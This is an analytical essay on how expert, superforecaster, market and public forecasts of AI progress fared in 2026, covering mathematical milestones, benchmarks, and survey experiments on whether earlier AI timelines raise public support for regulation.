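These nine months included the disappointment over GPT-5, the excitement over coding agents and the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the small net change is evidence against a lasting overreaction. But the panel's views could have shifted and then reversed between the two surveys. The AI Futures Project's timelines moved later and then earlier over much the same period.

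The panel underestimated progress on METR's time horizon. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Mythos at 3.1 hours. This passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey began, so panellists could have taken it into account.

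Their forecasts followed an older trend of doubling every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to 3.4 hours in the roughly eight months from the survey's launch to the end of the year. Doubling every four months, which fits recent models better, would bring it to 6.4 hours.

The longer-range forecasts departed from both trends. Experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts allowed up to four years for this growth, or more than three years per doubling. Superforecasters said 2028, which allows about 20 months per doubling. These medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but the experts as a group seem to have expected the trend to nearly stop after 2026. The experts' median date for AGI, if it comes before 2100, was 2050.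 This is close to the 2047 date that AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines able to do every task, though the definitions differ.

Forecasts from an earlier LEAP survey, in November and December 2025, had proved too low even sooner. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leaders had solved at most one each and three between them. Solving two more problems than the previous leaders combined is a real improvement, but much less than five years' progress in programming.

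### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That August and September, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. Their median forecasts, reported in *Wave 2* (2025), were close to what one would expect from the prize's history without any AI. If solutions arrive at random once every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25).

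| By the end of | Experts' median | One solution every 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

The match may be a coincidence, since many of the more optimistic panellists didn't use base rates. Still, the typical expert's estimate of AI's chance by 2030 was about the same as the historical base rate for anyone. A quarter of experts put AI's chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

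AI advanced in mathematics much faster than the median expert expected. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. According to TechSpot, the agents took 88 hours and wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In October OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-made solutions to other problems, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about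 prime numbers.

AI had therefore helped to solve two Millennium problems within 15 months of the LEAP survey. LEAP will still have to record the answer for 2027 as "no", because its question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. It waited more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, one of LEAP's coauthors, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. His forecast will score worse than one of 0% from someone who thought AI would never be good enough.

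Under the rule, a prize recognised by the end of 2027 would have needed a published proof by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. A median of 10% suggests that many experts overlooked this and were forecasting whether a problem would be solved by the end of 2027.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, mostly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need another 12 to 18 months. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes 20 months later, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though wrong about the company. The Clay Institute's president, by contrast, had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. This is one success among the many predictions AI executives make, and Mayland had to guess how seriously to take it.

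Other forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later. In November 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus showed an expected date of December 2059, in figures beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the date had moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and was 2035 just before the proof. The forecast moved about 25 years earlier in one year and was still nine years too late. Some people don't update their old forecasts on the site, so active forecasters probably expected a somewhat earlier date. AI forecasting did no better. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude put the chance of a proof at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

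Forecasting questions also differ in how much of the work an AI must do. Another question, Metaculus's *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required an AI to solve a Millennium problem without human help and a journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided the Riemann work until late on, so that proof might not meet this requirement and might still count as substantial help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of how it reached the Navier–Stokes result, because he and Alpöge had been working on a similar approach. But the Clay problem as written is solved, as Scientific American noted.

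### Whether the benchmarks gave warning

In 2025, LEAP's doubters pointed to Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. At the time, no model solved more than a tenth of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% that October. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. The later scores are on a revised version of the test, but the revision can't account for an increase that large.

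By 12 September AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A year earlier, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected FrontierMath as a whole to be saturated by the end of 2030.

By June, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, anyone who had doubted AI because of its low Tier 4 scores therefore had a reason to reconsider, and some mathematicians did. Daniel Litt, who had seen no improvement in GPT-5 the year before, attended a summit at OpenAI in August whose premise was that AI would become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) explains that the organisers had adopted this premise to focus the discussion, so it wasn't a forecast. That same month, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow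 up' math's hardest equations* said new results on fluid equations challenged AI's promise and suggested "a more human path forward".

Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

But the benchmarks did not indicate when the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems that have known solutions of at most 12 pages. In June the best model solved six or seven of ten, which Howlett (2026) reported under the headline *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. In October, a month after the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven and the best system built around it solved nine, each two more than in the previous round (First Proof (2026)).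 It would have been hard to guess from these scores that a Millennium problem had been solved between the two rounds.

One reason is that a benchmark usually measures how often a model succeeds, while an open problem has to be solved only once. OpenAI used an unreleased model and thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes, whereas Astra's whole First Proof run cost $36. Suppose a company makes 10,000 independent attempts at a problem and a computer can recognise a correct proof:

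| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% |

A test that allowed one attempt would show a score of about zero in every row of the table. OpenAI's agents worked together, so the table doesn't describe what they did, but it shows how steady improvement and heavy spending can produce a sudden success that ordinary scores don't reveal. There was no jump on the more general Epoch Capabilities Index either, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, within a point of the existing trend.

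This makes the solution of famous problems a poor early warning. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects that people now respond to each success by naming a harder test. Some of this is evasion, but people can also learn from a success that a task needed less general ability than they had supposed, as happened with chess. That explanation fits the Riemann proof less well, because the proof came after hundreds of results across many areas of mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tries to measure the change and says it has no precedent in the history of science.

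### The rush to P versus NP

Traders probably overreacted to the Riemann announcement. They had been putting about a 5% chance on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028, and within a week of the announcement the price implied more than 50%. P versus NP is a Millennium problem that asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. For that to be justified, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP was about to be solved as if it wasn't. AI's success at number theory is relevant evidence, but hardly that strong. Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% had been too low. The market's prices look more like careless trading than a considered view of AI, because it priced a verified answer within 37 days at 16%, and its prices for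 2029 and later were too low to be consistent with the price for 2028.

### Patel's new date

Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast on 13 November, a week before the Riemann announcement. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, which roughly halves his expected wait.

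Patel used to object that models knew many fields but never connected them to discover anything, and two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei why. By the autumn, models were routinely making such connections in mathematics. Patel also cites figures on how heavily AI companies rely on their own models. Over the summer, the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show fast adoption, but they don't measure how much the research improved.

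The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs less of this, because an AI company mostly wants a method that works, even if nobody has a theory of it, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas already available. Current AI is best at searching persistently through known ideas.

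Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't exploit. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

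This is a good reply about whether results can be checked, but it leaves out the cost of checking them. A computer can verify a proof cheaply, so a company can afford thousands of failed attempts. Testing a training method can require training a model. If each test cost $1 million, 10,000 tests would cost $10 billion, slightly more than Epoch estimates OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2025. Smaller tests are much cheaper, but their results don't always hold for large models. Success in mathematics is therefore stronger evidence about the parts of AI research that researchers can test on a small scale than about the rest.

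How much the evidence should change someone's forecast depends on how closely they think the two fields are linked. Suppose someone put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 20%. If they thought the year's mathematical results were four times as likely if superintelligence was coming by then than if it wasn't, those results should raise their estimate to 50%. If they thought the results were only one and a half times as likely, their estimate should rise to 27%. The Navier–Stokes proof and the hundreds of papers that followed shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, because the same improvement in AI probably produced most of them.

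Patel was right to revise his forecasts substantially, since the results contradicted a specific reason he had given for expecting slow progress. The results support his forecast for AI researchers better than his date for every other field. That date also requires automated research to make as much progress in about a year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which no result in mathematics tests.

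## Survey experiments on AI timelines and support for regulation

In 2026, Patel and several other forecasters moved their dates earlier after AI did things they hadn't expected so soon. The main experiment on whether earlier dates raise public support for regulation found almost no effect, though it asked about policies for jobs and not about AI safety. People who worry about AI often expect a larger effect, because they assume that if more people thought powerful AI was coming soon, more of them would want governments to regulate it quickly.

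### Three dates for losing jobs to AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no date. The results appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes them.

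Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation. In general, the shorter timelines didn't increase worry about jobs or support for any of these policies. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a text, and found them more worried about unemployment than the control group but no more supportive of the policies.

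UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that people who read about rapid AI development expected automation somewhat sooner, but not by a meaningful amount. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the study's abstract and with the release's own statement that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly.

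Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. The 2026 date may also not have been news, since many Americans already expected very capable AI within a couple of years. The difference could also be due to chance, since one statistically significant result and two nonsignificant ones are weak evidence that the three texts had different effects.

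The experiment could detect only large effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be between five and six percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise of three or four points.

Menon and Zhang based their study on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than about near ones. If so, an earlier date should make job losses feel more real. But when psychologists recently repeated the theory's classic experiments in many laboratories, they found only limited support for it, which makes the weak effect of dates less surprising.

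The study has other limits. It surveyed people once, so it can't show whether hearing the same forecast for months would change their minds. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2026 might want safety tests for new models without wanting a basic income. Reading a paragraph about what experts predict is also a poor substitute for watching a new model do one's own work.

### Promises and warnings from an invented politician

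Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, varied what people read about the effects of AI and automation, and left dates out of it. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, after registering their plans in advance. A control group read nothing. The others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

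- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. Then they said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave reasons, and chose whether to support one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

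| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

A warning about harm increased demand for government action by more than any effect that Menon and Zhang reported for dates, but the two experiments are hard to compare. An effect of 6.7 points would have had only about a two in three chance of being statistically significant between two of Menon and Zhang's groups, by the same rough calculation as before. The politician's statement also combined a prediction with a promise, so some people may have been agreeing with the promise rather than reacting to the prediction.

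All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts. Perhaps reading anything about the subject led people to choose more policies, since they could select as many as they liked.

The statements also moved people towards the middle. The pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs reduced people's concerns in the United States and Germany, but that responses again depended on what people had believed before.

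None of the statements made people more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements, since the warning did not change willingness to sign. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

The effects on policy views didn't last either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or for any particular policy. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have outweighed the effect of a short text that people had read once.

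Seeing AI at work may affect people's policy views more than reading about it. In an experiment that Battiston and colleagues cite, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task in their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Watching such a video is closer to perceiving a jump in AI progress than reading a forecast is. Real events may have a larger effect still. Support for regulation among local American officials rose 18 points over the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, though that survey had no comparison group.

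### Extending a fast-growing trend

An early date might also fail to alarm people because fast growth is hard to imagine. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to answer below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

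This error can affect views on policy. Early in the Covid pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans tended to think the virus was spreading at a steady rate, and that correcting this increased their support for social distancing.

No comparable experiment on AI seems to exist. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) asserts that people expect AI progress to continue in a straight line, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that policymakers risk underestimating how fast change will come, but neither paper tests its claim on human participants.

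Suppose models' time horizons rise from one hour to two and then to four, with four months between each. Someone who expects another two hours every four months would forecast 10 hours a year later, while someone who expects the doubling to continue would forecast 32. But the recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index is close to a straight line, so adding a constant amount each period would give about the right forecast there. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends a seven-month doubling to 2030, counts each doubling as a doubling of capability, and gets AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4". A researcher measuring bias in people's views of AI would first have to choose a scale, and the choice would partly determine the result.

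The expert panel's low forecasts for METR's time horizon look like an example of this bias, though the experts may also have had reasons to expect a slowdown. The bias should make the general public expect powerful AI too late, but polls show the opposite.

### Belief, support and priority

Polls on AI measure at least three things. *Belief* here means when someone expects powerful AI to arrive. *Support* means whether they favour a policy when asked about it. *Priority* means how much the issue matters to them compared with others, for example when they vote.

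Many Americans believe that powerful AI is close. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was two years away. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of 2,000 adults surveyed in autumn 2025 expected expert-level AI within two years. The questions differed, but the expected date seems to have moved about two years later between the surveys.

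Many people probably have no settled idea of what they are forecasting. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that the same 2023 respondents put "general intelligence" two years away and "human-level AI" five years away, and that 20% thought some AIs were already sentient. A new model that leads experts to shorten their timelines may therefore have little effect on the public's, which are already short and loosely held.

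Support for regulation is high. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules and organised the 2023 pause letter, so its wording may have raised support. But a university poll had a similar result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The poll took place in February and March 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The share was 53% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats.

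This support doesn't depend on expecting expert-level AI soon. If 73% want heavy regulation and only 49% expect expert-level AI within two years, at least 24% of the public want the regulation without expecting the AI by then. That is almost half of those who expect it later or have no date in mind. Expectations of harm seem to matter more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, 83% of those who thought AI's impact would be very negative wanted more regulation, compared with 43% of those who thought it would be very positive. A poll can't show which opinion came first, but the pattern fits the experiments, in which a warning about harm changed people's views and an earlier date mostly didn't.

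Few Americans, however, treat technology as a top priority. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 an average of about 0.6% named computers or advancing technology. Epoch AI reports that respondents to AI Digest's forecasting survey had expected 2%, and that a few had forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would cause a spike in attention.

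The share of respondents naming technology in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* had risen only slightly by late 2026. It was 1% in August and September, as it had been in April, when Mythos Preview was announced, and below half a percent in the other months since January. These changes are too small to interpret, because half a percent of the 1,200 adults interviewed in July is six people (Gallup, 2026).

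Gallup's question may miss some concern about AI, because someone who fears AI will take jobs could answer "unemployment". But only 1% gave that answer in September, and people could name more than one problem. Other measures show growing anxiety. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, notes that AI was the fastest-rising issue in one January survey but still wasn't among Americans' top twenty.

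Voters still ranked other issues above AI ahead of the November midterm elections. The economy was their top issue in Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), and the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). In another poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. The same article cites a survey in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Unlike a forecast about 2027, a data centre planned nearby gives people a specific decision to oppose.

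### What a perceived jump would have to change

To affect policy through public opinion, a perceived jump in AI progress would mainly have to raise the priority voters give to regulation. Suppose that 65% of voters want stricter rules for AI but only 1% of voters choose a candidate on that basis. If a new model raised support to 75%, a candidate who ignored the issue would lose hardly any more votes than before. If support stayed at 65% but 10% of voters began to choose on that basis, the candidate could lose about ten times as many votes.

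Politicians have had little reason to try to bring this about. Borwein and colleagues (2024), whom Battiston and colleagues cite, found that candidates who promise to protect workers don't gain support from automation and AI the way they do from offshoring. Voters also see less difference between the parties on AI than on other issues. In the Annenberg poll, 24% of people thought Kamala Harris would have done about as well as Trump on AI regulation, the largest share for any policy area. People who see no difference between the candidates on AI can't use their vote to change AI policy, even if they care about it.

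A jump can also affect policy by changing the priorities of a few officials. The White House responded to Mythos Preview with an order in early June, although fewer than one American in two hundred named technology as a top problem in either May or June. Public support probably made the order easier to defend, but it predated the model, and voters were not pressing for action. The surveys by Menon and Zhang and by Battiston and colleagues sampled the general public, so they provide little evidence about how an official would respond to a private briefing on what a new model can do.
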